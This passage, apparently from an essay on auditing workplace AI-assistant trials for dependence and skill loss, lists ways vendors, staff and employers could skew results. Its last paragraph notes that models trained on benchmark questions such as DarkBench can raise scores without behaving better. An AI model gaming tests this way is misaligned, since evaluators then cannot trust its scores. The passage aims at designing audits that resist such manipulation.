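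The experiment offers more opportunities to skew the results. To report high use, a vendor could count every draft that appeared. To report no harm, it could stop after two weeks, before anyone had lost much skill, set a writing test so easy that everyone scored well, or leave out people who didn't finish. If the most dependent staff avoided the test, dropping them would make the default look safer. The auditor should publish a plan beforehand that fixes the definitions, the length and the treatment of missing results, as Allcott and colleagues did.

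Staff can distort the results without meaning to. Someone in the default-off group might use a chatbot on her own phone, which would lower that group's unaided scores and hide some of the harm. Others might use AI secretly during the test, as many participants did in Shen and Tamkin's early trials. And if managers have praised the assistant for months, people may doubt that their final choice is private.

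Employers can also meet a standard without properly checking for dependence. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes a checklist on overreliance and loss of skill. One item requires the organisation to reassess its patterns of reliance periodically. This is sensible, but a council could meet the requirement by glancing at a usage chart. A mandatory annual test of a sample of staff working without the assistant would be harder to fake.

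Benchmarks are easy to game because developers can train models on them. Kran and colleagues suggest training models on DarkBench to make them safer, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat benchmark scores as targets. The warning is better advice for an audit because a model trained on the test questions may improve its score without behaving better elsewhere. For the same reason, an auditor should keep some of the letters in the unaided writing test secret until the day staff take it.
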